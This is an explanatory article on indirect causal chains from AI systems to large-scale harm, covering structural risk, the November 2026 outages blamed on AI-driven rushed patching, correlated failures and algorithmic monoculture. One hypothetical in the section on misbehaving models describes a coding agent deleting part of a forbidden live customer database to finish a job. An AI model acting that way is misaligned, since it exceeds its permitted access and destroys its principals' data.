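# Indirect causal chains from deployed AI systems to large-scale harm

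## What an indirect chain from AI to harm is

An indirect causal chain from AI to harm is a sequence of events that begins with the use of an AI system, ends in harm to people, and includes at least one necessary step outside any AI system, such as a manager's decision or a government's reaction. The AI system at the start may work exactly as its makers intended. Safety researchers usually look for a faulty model or a person who abuses a working one, but an indirect chain can occur without either. The worry is that such harm could grow to affect a whole society while every AI system involved keeps passing its tests.

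To see the parts of an indirect chain, suppose the hospitals in one region buy an AI system that forecasts how much of each drug they will need.

1. The forecasts are accurate, so the hospitals cut their stock of a heart drug from thirty days' supply to three.
2. The hospitals' orders become steady and predictable, so the regional wholesaler needs less spare stock and closes one of its two warehouses.
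3. With one warehouse left, a flood on its access road stops deliveries to every hospital in the region.
4. The stoppage lasts a week, the hospitals run out after three days, and patients go without the drug.

Each numbered line is a *link*, a step of the form "A makes B happen, or makes it more likely". Nobody in the story acts unreasonably, since the forecasts were right about demand, low stocks save money, and a half-empty warehouse costs money. The *proximate cause* of a harm is the last cause before it, here the stopped deliveries. An investigator who started from the patients would probably trace the harm back only as far as the flood. A *background condition* is a standing fact that doesn't set off any event, but the chain would have broken without it. The background conditions here include that the only road to the warehouse crosses a flood plain and that no law requires hospitals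 to hold a reserve.

"Chain" is a simplification, because the flood does not follow from anything before it. Engineers who study accidents in aviation and nuclear power prefer to speak of contributing factors, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) urges people who build AI to do the same. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly argues that AI governance should replace "this model caused that harm" with configurations of causes that interact over time. Links are still worth writing down, because an analyst can check them one at a time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) requires a separate argument for each link in every proposed route to catastrophe, and does not count evidence for one link as evidence for the rest.

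AI developers who try to find harms in advance rely on threat models and evaluations. A *threat model* describes how a harm could come about, including who or what would cause it, the steps involved, the abilities of the AI system that would be used, and how much damage would result. An *evaluation* is a systematic assessment of a model or system, before or after release. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) includes "potential impacts" among the things an evaluation may assess, but in practice most evaluations measure what a model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses the two together to address misuse. Researchers identify the dangerous abilities from the threat model, build a set of tasks that stand in for those abilities, and fix a score above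 which misuse becomes possible. If the model scores lower, they can argue that it needs no special safeguards. Because the tests are based on the threat model, they cover only routes to harm that someone has already described. The obvious evaluation for the drug forecaster is a test of forecast accuracy, which it would pass.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Much of the vocabulary for indirect chains comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). They objected to sorting all AI risks into misuse and accident. Misuse means that people use AI for unethical and usually malicious ends, for example by faking video to disrupt an election. Accident means that a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that analysts who think in these terms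 tend to look only at the last step before the harm and so propose remedies for that step: ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. Often the chain is much longer and offers more places to intervene.

The pair wanted to add *structure*, meaning the environment and incentives in which people act, which technology can change. Their historical example is the railway before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped to turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, as the pair acknowledge. A deterred criminal or a more careful engineer would have made a harm from misuse or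 accident much less likely, but a structural risk stays about the same when one person behaves differently. The pair suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask what set it off.

Their fullest example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each nuclear state being able to strike back after a first strike. To do that, a state must keep some missiles and submarines where an enemy cannot find or destroy them. AI, together with other new technologies, could let a rival collect and process enough data to track those forces and the command systems behind them. The state that owns them would then start to fear losing them in a single attack. In a crisis, that fear puts pressure on even a purely defensive government to escalate first, because it might lose the means to respond if it waits. AI would then have raised the risk of war even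 if no AI system were used in the fighting.

No chain of this kind has reached its final step, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that its plausibility "remains to be seen". Kilian (2024) notes in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* that better remote sensing had already been increasing worry about vulnerable arsenals for over a decade, so AI would speed up an existing trend. Kilian also notes that a *suspected* ability to destroy an arsenal may be enough to upset the balance. If so, a test showing that the tracking system works poorly would remove the danger only if the frightened government believed the result.

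Structural conditions, such as competition, also affect how AI is built and used. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, as would weaker incentives to take the risk.

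Kilian's paper sorts these two-way effects into three categories. *Antecedent structural causes* are existing norms and incentives that make AI more dangerous. One example is software developers' custom of publishing their work openly. Publishing a powerful model this way also gives it to hostile states and to anyone willing to remove its safeguards. In *antecedent AI system causes*, the technology comes first and changes society, as in the nuclear case or in the effect of social media algorithms on politics. In *deleterious feedback loops*, each change strengthens the next. For example, companies release models early to stay ahead, governments invest heavily for reasons of national security, the money intensifies commercial competition, and rival states respond in kind.

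Kilian concedes that the sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", and the hospital story illustrates the difficulty. The forecasts came before the smaller stocks, which makes the AI system the antecedent cause, but the hospitals bought the forecasts because they were already under pressure to save money. Some examples are also better supported than others. Kilian relies heavily on what is "widely believed" for the claim that recommendation algorithms drive political polarisation, which is weak support for such an important link.

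Clarke and Whittlestone had already tried to define the concept more clearly in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). They treat structure mainly as a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, rather than as a list of risks. Structural factors, in their sense, are incentives that make even competent and well-intentioned people more likely to do things that end in harm. The Uber crash can therefore be partly an accident and partly structural. They single out two groups of cases that this perspective brings into view. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as that crash. The second is "non-AI" risks that AI helps to cause but whose proximate cause need not involve AI, such as the nuclear example and the hospital shortage.

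They find it unclear where structural risk would end if someone did treat it as a category. Defining it as the risks in which structural causes are especially important would leave the boundary vague, so they conclude that it makes little sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI is structural. Clarke later went further in a reply to a comment under the post, doubting that the abstraction was worth having. Clarke argued that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often a mixture of all three, and that it is "pretty unclear" what it means for a case to be mostly one of them.

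Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, classes the large majority of existential risk from AI as structural and compares it to climate change. In the comments, Krueger and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed mostly about whether "structural" or "accident" misleads people more harmfully. Shah objected that "structural" lets people off too lightly. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point about rhetoric but worried that talk of accidents makes the solution look like more careful developers, when incentives will keep pushing developers towards less care.

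Two years later Shah and colleagues published a much narrower definition. They group severe risks under misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural harms, in their sense, arise between several people, organisations or AI systems, and would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. They then set structural risks aside because these often require new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily supply. The hospital shortage does not clearly fit this definition. One manager would have prevented it by keeping the second warehouse open, although the next manager, with the same costs to cover, might well have closed it. So a chain can be indirect without being structural in the strict sense.

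### When no single model misbehaves

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that risks from weaving AI into society do not require any single AI system "to behave badly". Many writers on the subject say something similar, but "badly" could mean a broken rule, a wrong answer or a regrettable effect. Systems engineering has more precise terms. A *specification* defines the behaviour that the builders want. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, distinguish *verification*, showing that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"), from *validation*, making sure that the specification and the finished system serve the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?").

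Here, "no single model misbehaves" means that every model in the chain meets its specification and passes its own tests. The definition requires both conditions because a model can pass every test and still depart from its specification in an untested situation, but it does not require validation.

Safety engineers have long known of accidents in which every component did what its specification required, as Kroll and colleagues point out. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can also happen with AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It gives a deliberately small example with three capabilities, where the third is forbidden and anyone who has the first two can reach it. One agent has the first capability and another has the second. Each is safe on its own because it cannot reach the forbidden capability, but together they can. *Pandora's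 Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a different formal model. Both proofs concern groups of AI agents, but the logic of the small example would be the same if a company or a person had one of the two capabilities.

Four cases show where the definition draws its line.

The first example is a credit-scoring model that every bank in a country uses. It scores applicants as its builders specified and passes each bank's checks. In a downturn, all the banks reject the same borrowers in the same month, and sound businesses close because they can't get loans. This counts as an indirect chain from AI to harm. The harm comes from how many banks use the model, and a bank can't detect that by testing its own copy.

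A chain from AI to harm can be indirect whether or not the model misbehaves. If thousands of firms use the same model and their tests miss a rare bug, an unusual date could trigger it and stop work at all of them on the same morning. The model would have misbehaved, because it departed from its specification. The chain could still be indirect, because the harm also depended on the firms' lack of any backup, which lies outside the model. Their shared use of the model also turned a small fault into a correlated failure, meaning failures that coincide more often than independent ones would.

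An agent that breaks a rule does not count either. Suppose a company forbids its coding agent to touch the live customer database, and the agent deletes part of it to finish a job. Shah and colleagues would call this misalignment if the agent knowingly acted against the developer's intent, and a mistake if it did not know it was causing harm. It is misbehaviour in both cases. If nobody had written the rule down, though, the agent might have met its specification, and the case would be much harder to classify.

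The engagement-maximising recommender is a disputed case for that reason. Suppose it succeeds in choosing posts that keep people on a site, but over some years makes their politics more extreme. Kilian treats such algorithms as a source of structural risk. Grey and Segerie, by contrast, use "misalignment" for systems that work exactly as programmed but pursue goals in conflict with what people actually wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying error "goal misspecification", in which the stated objective is a poor stand-in for the intended one. The disagreement turns on whose intention matters, because the recommender does what the company intended but not what the public wanted. It counts under the definition above, which takes the specification to be what the builders wrote, not what society would have wished. The drawback of this definition is that a builder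 could make almost any harmful system "well-behaved" by writing a bad enough specification, so finding that no model misbehaved does not clear anyone of blame.

Harms that arise beyond the model already appear in the public record. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied 1,901 reported AI incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and coded each by where the harm arose. They placed 1,107 in the capabilities of the AI system, 472 in its interaction with people and 315, about one in six, in its wider effects on society. In one incident, changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income and, with it, press freedom. The proportions are rough because the databases depend on press coverage and because language models did the coding,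 agreeing less often about where a harm arose than about what type it was. Long chains are probably also under-counted because press reports tend to focus on a more immediate cause, as a reporter would have done by covering the hospital shortage as a story about a flood.

### Structural risk, systemic risk and catastrophe

Structural risk is risk from the way a technology changes incentives, power and surroundings, rather than from its misuse or malfunction. The term describes the source of a harm, not its size. Clarke and Whittlestone count both nuclear war and the erosion of privacy by cheaper surveillance as structural risks.

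Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, such as a banking sector or a power grid, will fail, rather than just one of its parts. Usage varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to roughly what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) uses it for large-scale threats to entire societies or economies. EU law uses it more narrowly, for risks tied to the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models.

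A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a society or larger. Grey and Segerie use a higher threshold, about a tenth of the world's population, and apply the word only to disasters from which humanity can eventually recover. An existential catastrophe permanently ends or severely damages humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki list extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment could happen without any acute disaster, if people gradually lose influence as AI replaces human participation.

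## How to tell whether AI caused a harm: the outages of November 2026

Between 10 and 17 November 2026, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had serious computer failures, and a fault in the air traffic control network grounded planes across the United States. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested that AI had contributed to the failures by finding so many security flaws that organisations were straining their own systems in the rush to fix them. His explanation involves neither an attack nor a faulty model. If he is right, the outages are a real example of an indirect causal chain from AI to harm, but the evidence varies greatly from one outage to the next.

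### Cause, contribution and coincidence

When people ask whether AI caused an outage, they may have any of four relations in mind.

- An effect *counterfactually depends* on a cause if, without the cause, the effect would not have happened. A cook leaves a pan of oil on a lit stove and the kitchen burns; with the stove off, it would not have.
- A cause can *contribute without being necessary*. Ten people push a stalled car that eight could have moved.
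- An effect is *overdetermined* if two causes are present at once and either would have been enough. Two wildfires reach a house together, and each alone would have destroyed it.
- Two events can merely *coincide in time*. A bank's website crashes on the morning the bank changes its logo.

The usual starting point is counterfactual dependence, which lawyers call the "but for" test. Under this test, an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when a harm is overdetermined. If two wildfires reach a house and each would have destroyed it alone, removing one would not have saved the house, so by this test neither fire caused the loss. The test can also identify many causes at once. A kitchen fire may depend on the pan, the gas supply and the phone call that drew the cook out of the room, and the test alone gives no reason to care about one more than another.

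The test also needs a definite alternative to compare with. "Without AI" could mean that a bank's security staff had no AI tools while hackers kept theirs. The bank would then have installed fewer fixes and perhaps suffered more break-ins. Or it could mean that nobody had such tools, in which case many of the flaws would probably have stayed hidden from both sides. The second alternative is the right one for judging whether AI led to an outage, and the first is the right one for judging whether the bank was wrong to use the tools.

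### The banks and the NSA network

For much of Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase customers could not access their accounts or make transfers. Gatz (2026), in *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks*, reported that the problem also affected some branches and other companies' apps that connect to Chase. Customers of Wells Fargo, Capital One, Bank of America, U.S. Bank and the payment service Zelle complained too, and two days later nobody had established whether those companies had their own failures or were affected by Chase's. WSOC TV's *Customers fear systemic vulnerability amid wave of tech failures* (2026) counted the Chase outage as the third nationwide interruption to banking in seven days. On Tuesday, CNN reported that NSANet, the NSA's internal network for classified material, was down.

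The explanation involving AI concerns patches. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use to get into a system, and a *patch* is a software change that fixes it. The proposed chain has five links.

1. AI models find vulnerabilities in the software of banks and agencies much faster than people used to.
2. Attackers have similar models, so managers want every flaw closed at once, and patches pile up.
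3. Staff cut testing short to keep up.
4. A poorly tested patch, or several installed together, breaks an old system that nobody designed for such rapid change.
5. Customers lose access to their money, and NSA staff to part of their network.

There is good evidence that the patching load grew and that the pressure to patch quickly was real. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, a record, compared with about 170 a year earlier. That same month, PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the bank had assigned 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to work on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos and other leading AI models had discovered. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers had been using ARTEX,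 an AI tool for testing a system's defences, to automate attacks since August. Some of them had gained privileged access in under three hours.

The evidence that staff cut testing short is thinner. Cliff Steinhauer, a director at the National Cybersecurity Alliance, told Forlini (*A failure of implementation*, 2026) that there isn't always time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit known flaws. He was describing a general problem, not what happened at Chase or the NSA.

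The evidence on whether a patch broke these particular systems consists almost entirely of people's statements. Prokerala's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that Warner, in his statement of 17 November, called the assessment preliminary, named no affected systems and gave no technical findings. A spokesperson for Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches contributed to both the NSA outage and the "banking outages". Three unnamed people told the *Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress the same thing. Warner's office and the newspaper may not be independent sources, since Warner sits on the Intelligence Committee and his office could easily have heard the same briefings.

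The best witness is probably Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported on 24 November that he blamed real-time AI security patching for the recent glitches. Moynihan spoke on the record and can find out what happened inside at least one of the banks. But he has a motive to prefer this explanation, because it attributes the glitches to protecting customers rather than to neglecting the bank's computers. He is also not especially well placed to know what went wrong at JPMorgan.

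JPMorgan blamed a software bug in systems on its own premises. The NSA described a "temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance and said that its most important functions kept working. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that the incidents were related and attributed each to its own technical cause. Based on such statements, Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the *Washington Sun*'s central claim misleading and the wider theory about AI and patching unproven.

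"Unproven" seems right, but the official statements contradict the theory less than the fact-check suggests. A patch can introduce a software bug, and organisations often install patches during scheduled maintenance, so JPMorgan's explanation would rule out the theory only if the bug was old or came from an unrelated change. Rubio's denial doesn't rule it out either. Several organisations could each break a different system with a different patch, so that every outage had its own technical cause even though the same pressure to patch led to all of them. However, routine maintenance planned in advance does not sound much like an emergency. Moynihan's statement makes it fairly likely that hurried patching caused some of the trouble at Bank of America, but it is still unclear whether it did so at Chase or NSANet.

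If patches caused the outages, AI could have contributed even if no one could trace a particular outage to it. Suppose a bank used to install 170 patches a month and now installs 1,400 (the totals from Microsoft's updates), and each patch has the same small chance of breaking something. The expected number of breakages rises about eightfold, and the extra patches account for (1,400 − 170) / 1,400, or about 88 per cent, of them. But we can't tell from these numbers whether any single breakage came from an extra patch or from one the bank would have installed anyway. AI's share of the breakages would be higher if hurried testing made each patch riskier, and lower if AI caused only part of the increase in patches. The calculation also leaves out outages unrelated to patches.

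### The ground stop of 13 November

At about 3:30 p.m. on Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a nationwide ground stop, which bars planes from taking off. Radar and radio feeds had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. The FAA lifted the order at around 8:15 p.m. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

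Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, explained the failure to a House committee on 1 December. A technician from L3Harris, the FAA's telecommunications contractor, was at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where fibre-optic lines were replacing old copper wires. An attempt to install a new router on 21 October had failed. On 13 November the technician tried again, had great difficulty and "ultimately forced it through", unaware that the fibre line had a fault. This caused a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the network with signals. KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* gives the rate as 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

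L3Harris had published a different account the night before. It blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, "compounded" by a recent upgrade from copper to fibre, and left out the faulty line and the forced installation. HPE, which makes the new routers under the Juniper brand, said its equipment had been "working as configured".

The two accounts could both be true. A fault in the fibre might have pushed traffic onto the copper backup, where mismatched routers then kept trying and failing to connect. The FAA already had 68 routers of the same model in service, so the model alone was evidently not enough to bring down the network. But another new router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had also malfunctioned, which is hard to explain by one technician's mistake in Arkansas. Engineers could test both explanations by rebuilding the El Dorado connection in a laboratory, once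 with a sound fibre line and once with matching routers, to see which change stops the flood.

Everyone involved also has a stake in who gets blamed. Sean Duffy, the Transportation Secretary, repeatedly blamed L3Harris and used the ground stop to ask Congress for $50 billion to modernise the system. But a person familiar with the investigation said that the FAA had supervised the contractor's work and tested it before signing off, according to Inland News Today's *FAA says it has preliminary culprits for nationwide ground stop* (2026). Press reports also disagree about whether the analysis is complete. Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel* reports that Bedford told Congress it was. Inland News Today quotes him directly, calling it "preliminary" and still under evaluation, so its account is safer to rely on.

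On Bedford's account, the ground stop was not overdetermined, because it would not have happened without both the bad installation and the faulty line. If the line had been sound, the router would presumably have connected normally, and if the technician had given up, as in October, the fault would have stayed harmless for a while longer.

AI plays no part in any step reported in either account. The technician was carrying out a planned hardware upgrade, not closing a security flaw, and L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites. The FAA had introduced an AI-assisted traffic management tool at Washington-area airports in September, over the objections of a local congressman, Don Beyer, but Gatz found nothing in the public record that ties the tool to the failure. As far as anyone knows, the timing was a coincidence. The ground stop does support a broader claim that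 Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, made about the outages in general, that new technology can overwhelm very old computer systems, but this would be true even if AI had found no vulnerabilities.

The published figures for flights differ mainly because they count different things. MPR News says the FAA halted "thousands" of flights, which refers to planes held up by the order itself. Gulf News gives more than 16,000 cancellations. Gatz reports thousands of cancellations through the weekend and 532 flights "affected" at four Virginia airports. A plane that waits four hours and then leaves has been affected but not cancelled. An airline may also cancel a Sunday flight, long after the order has ended, because the aircraft is in the wrong city. The 16,000 is therefore probably a total for several days, though Gulf News does not give the dates it covers. The reported lengths of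 the stop, from four hours to four and a half, are probably rounded, since Gatz's times make it about four and three-quarters. Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, put the cost to travellers at more than $1.9 billion in lost time and related expenses.

### Microsoft, Apple and United

In the week's best-documented failure, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services went down on 12 November for about a day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, traces the outage to a hidden defect in Windows that affected only the set-up used by Exchange Online, the company's email service. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, and traffic from Teams had moved onto the same machines, when North American use reached its daily peak. Servers stopped responding, and the service automatically redistributed their traffic.

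Microsoft says that the three conditions would normally have done no harm without the defect. The defect seems to have been present for months without causing problems. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026), describing the company's preliminary review, says that more than three months passed without trouble after Microsoft began to roll out a software fix for the servers in question. So the outage depended on both the defect and the extra load, and an engineer could have prevented it by removing either.

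Microsoft told reporters that the cause was "not related to cyber or AI". The outage would still belong to the proposed chain if the software fix introduced the defect and Microsoft had written that fix to close a vulnerability that AI had found. No one has reported that this was the fix's purpose, and its rollout began by early August at the latest, well before the record update in October. Microsoft's records of why its engineers made the change would show whether they were responding to an AI finding.

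Apple's mail, photo and sign-in services failed for several hours on the evening of 10 November, and a week later the company had not disclosed a cause. Even less is known about the outage at United Airlines. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, lists a major system outage that forced the airline to delay and cancel flights, but gives no cause, and no public explanation appears to have followed by early December. The headline attributes "the massive outages" to AI, and the article counts both United's outage and the ground stop among them. The article relies on reporting by the *Washington Sun*, whose three unnamed sources described what bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress. Neither the banks nor the NSA had any obvious way of knowing what went wrong at an airline.

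### Is AI to blame?

*Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) makes the most sweeping version of the argument, that the outages were most likely the "first true wave of unintended consequences" of powerful AI. Its list of causes does not fit this claim well. The list begins with updates to old systems, and it includes the ground stop there, as a replacement of copper with fibre that went very badly. The ground stop would still have happened if AI had never found a flaw.

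Many outages within a few days can suggest a single cause even when there is none, because large organisations have outages all the time and reporters cover more minor incidents once the public is alarmed. On the evening of 17 November, firefighters went to CIA headquarters after reports of smoke and found a problem with the heating and ventilation system, and the incident became part of that week's coverage. Earlier months had unexplained trouble as well. International Business Times' *Bank of America Down?* (2026) described customers who couldn't get into their accounts on Friday 16 October, at a time when the bank had not confirmed any outage. News about the bank's 4,000 workers fixing flaws found by AI had come out the day before, but so far only the timing suggests that the two are connected.

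According to every account so far, AI did not cause the ground stop. Microsoft denies that AI caused its outage, and the claim can't be tested for Apple or United. AI probably contributed to some of the bank outages, which is a much weaker claim than saying it caused them.

Even there, AI would be only one of several contributors. Amit Shah, founder of the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that an AI tool can spot a flaw almost instantly but may miss "what else breaks when you fix it". Shah added that whoever approves the patch sees only the tool's recommendation, not the other systems the patch will affect. The operator, the bank or agency that runs the system, would be another contributor because it decides how much testing a patch must pass.

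Counterfactual dependence cannot divide the responsibility among them, because the outage may depend on every step equally. Without the tool's finding there would have been no patch, without the approval nobody would have installed it, and longer testing might have caught the mistake. Blame depends more on what each party could have known and changed. An employee with three minutes per patch and no list of connected systems could do little, so most of the responsibility would move to the managers who set the pace. If the tool had rated a trivial flaw as an emergency, its developer would be more responsible. The tool might then have departed from its specification, and the outage would no longer be a case in which every model behaved as intended. Forlini raises the possibility that AI tools overstated the danger, but nobody has published the ratings that would show whether they did.

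Steinhauer sees the outages as part of a necessary phase rather than a sign of any failure. He expects the number of newly found flaws to rise to a peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems. He compares patching to road repair, where closing a cracked bridge holds up traffic but a collapse would be "obviously worse".

Steinhauer's bridge comparison is a good defence of patching, but it doesn't show that patching didn't cause the outages, since closing a bridge does cause a traffic jam. Installing a patch that brings down a bank for a day can still be the right decision if the break-ins it prevented were likely enough, and bad enough, to outweigh the outage. The FBI's warning about ARTEX gives Steinhauer some support. Stronger support would come from data on how many organisations that left the same flaws open were broken into, and how much damage the attackers did. The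 comparison also oversimplifies the choice, because a bank can immediately fix the flaws that attackers are already using and test the remaining patches for longer. Steinhauer would probably reply that attackers keep working while the tests run, in which case the right delay depends on how fast they work.

### What would settle it

Most of the missing evidence is already in the private records of the organisations that failed. For the banks and the NSA, each link in the proposed chain has a record that could confirm or refute it.

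| Link | Record to check | What would count against the link |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds the flaw | The list of vulnerabilities, showing who or what found each one and when | A person or an ordinary scanning tool found it |
| Patches pile up | Patches waiting and installed, month by month | The load was no higher than in months without outages |
| Staff cut testing short | Test logs and approval times, set beside the organisation's own rules | The patch went through every normal test |
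| The patch breaks the system | The change log of the failed system, and what engineers did to restore it | The bug was older than the patch, or removing the patch made no difference |
| Customers lose access | Transaction logs from each bank | A bank's own systems kept working and only its links to Chase failed |

The most important evidence is the change log, the dated list of every alteration to a system. It would show whether anyone had patched the machines that failed at Chase in the hours or days beforehand. If engineers removed a patch and the service came back, they came close to running the counterfactual test in practice. It would also help to know whether the fault returned when they put the patch back on a test machine. An investigator might find two changes in the log, each of which would have stopped the service by itself. The outage would then be overdetermined, and it would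 be a mistake to rule out the patch as a cause because the other change would have been enough.

Even a complete change log would not show whether AI had made the outage more likely. To find out, someone would have to compare it with earlier months, counting outages and patches at many banks over a year or two with one definition of an outage, and see whether the two rise together. If patching caused the outages, the banks that patched fastest should have had the most trouble. October 2026, the month of Microsoft's record update, is a useful check, because it should also have been a bad month if a surge in patches is enough to break old systems. Nobody seems to have published such a count. It should cover more than the days just after each patch, since Microsoft's defect caused trouble only on a busy afternoon more than three months later.

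## Why separate AI systems can fail at the same time

AI systems that have never exchanged data can still fail at the same time. A *common cause* is one fault or condition that makes several systems fail without any of them affecting the others, as when a late frost ruins every orchard in a valley. In a *cascade*, each failing part brings down others that depend on it. The flood of connection attempts behind the ground stop of 13 November was a cascade. If Senator Warner is right about the banks, the rush to patch was a common cause, because each bank could break its own systems regardless of what happened at the others.

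An organisation that isolates its AI system from everyone else's has some protection against cascades but none against a common cause. Common causes are also harder to spot in advance, because systems can fail together without a cable, contract or data feed connecting them.

### The arithmetic of backups

Engineers often install several copies of a critical part so that a single failure does no harm. Suppose three systems each have a 0.01 probability of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail that month is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

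Failures are rarely that independent, since the three systems may have the same manufacturer or the same careless maintenance crew. Reliability engineers allow for this with the *beta-factor model*. They assume that a share β of each system's failures comes from a cause that disables all the systems together, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of n systems fails with probability p, then

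P(all n fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The term βp is the probability that the shared cause occurs. The other term is the probability that all n systems fail from separate causes in the same month. With p = 0.01, n = 3 and β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.001 and separate causes contribute 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. All three systems therefore fail together about once in a thousand months, a thousand times as often as the independent calculation predicts, even though the shared cause accounts for only one in ten of each system's failures.

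A fourth copy would hardly help, because it reduces only the coincidence term, which is already tiny. The engineers have to lower p or β to get below one in a thousand.

Lowering p can backfire if it raises β. Suppose three hospitals replace their different forecasting tools with newer ones that fail half as often but have much more in common, so that p falls to 0.005 and β rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The probability that all three fail together is now about 0.0025, two and a half times what it was. Each hospital would still see a clear improvement in its own tests, because testing a single product, as a vendor can do, only provides an estimate of p. Estimating β requires comparing several vendors' products on the same cases.

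The model is crude because it assumes the shared cause always disables every system, but real causes often disable only some. It is most useful for showing how quickly a small amount of sharing cancels the benefit of extra copies.

### A better algorithm can make joint choices worse

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even in ordinary conditions, without an unusual event comparable to a crop disease.

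In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. An employer can rank the candidates by its own judgement or buy a ranking produced by an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either employer's judgement, but it produces the same ranking for both.

For example, suppose there are three candidates: a star worth 100 to an employer, an average candidate worth 10 and a poor one worth nothing. A good ranking puts them in that order, while a bad ranking puts the average candidate first, the poor one second and the star last. Each employer, judging independently of the other, produces a good ranking 80 per cent of the time. The algorithm produces one 90 per cent of the time.

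| How the employers rank | Average value to each employer | Chance that someone hires the star |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 53 | 96% |
| One uses the algorithm | 58.5 with the algorithm, 49.5 without | 98% |
| Both use the algorithm | 50 | 90% |

An employer gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. It gets 58.5 instead of 53 if the rival relies on judgement, and 50 instead of 49.5 if the rival uses the algorithm. So both use it, and each ends up with 50, less than the 53 each would have had if both had relied on judgement. Employers who both rely on judgement miss the star only if both make a mistake, which happens 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), whereas a single bad ranking from a shared algorithm misleads them both 10 per cent of the time.

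The theorem extends this result to a broad class of ranking methods that satisfy two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate is still better on average than its second. Second, the employer who chooses second does better if the first employer's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both employers will rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people in total if neither did.

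The proof starts with a break-even algorithm, one just accurate enough that an employer whose rival uses it does equally well with or without it. An employer who relies on judgement does better against a rival who also relies on judgement than against one who uses the algorithm, because the less accurate rival is more likely to leave the star candidate available. Both employers would therefore gain if both gave up the break-even algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each employer strictly prefers to use it, but most of the joint loss remains.

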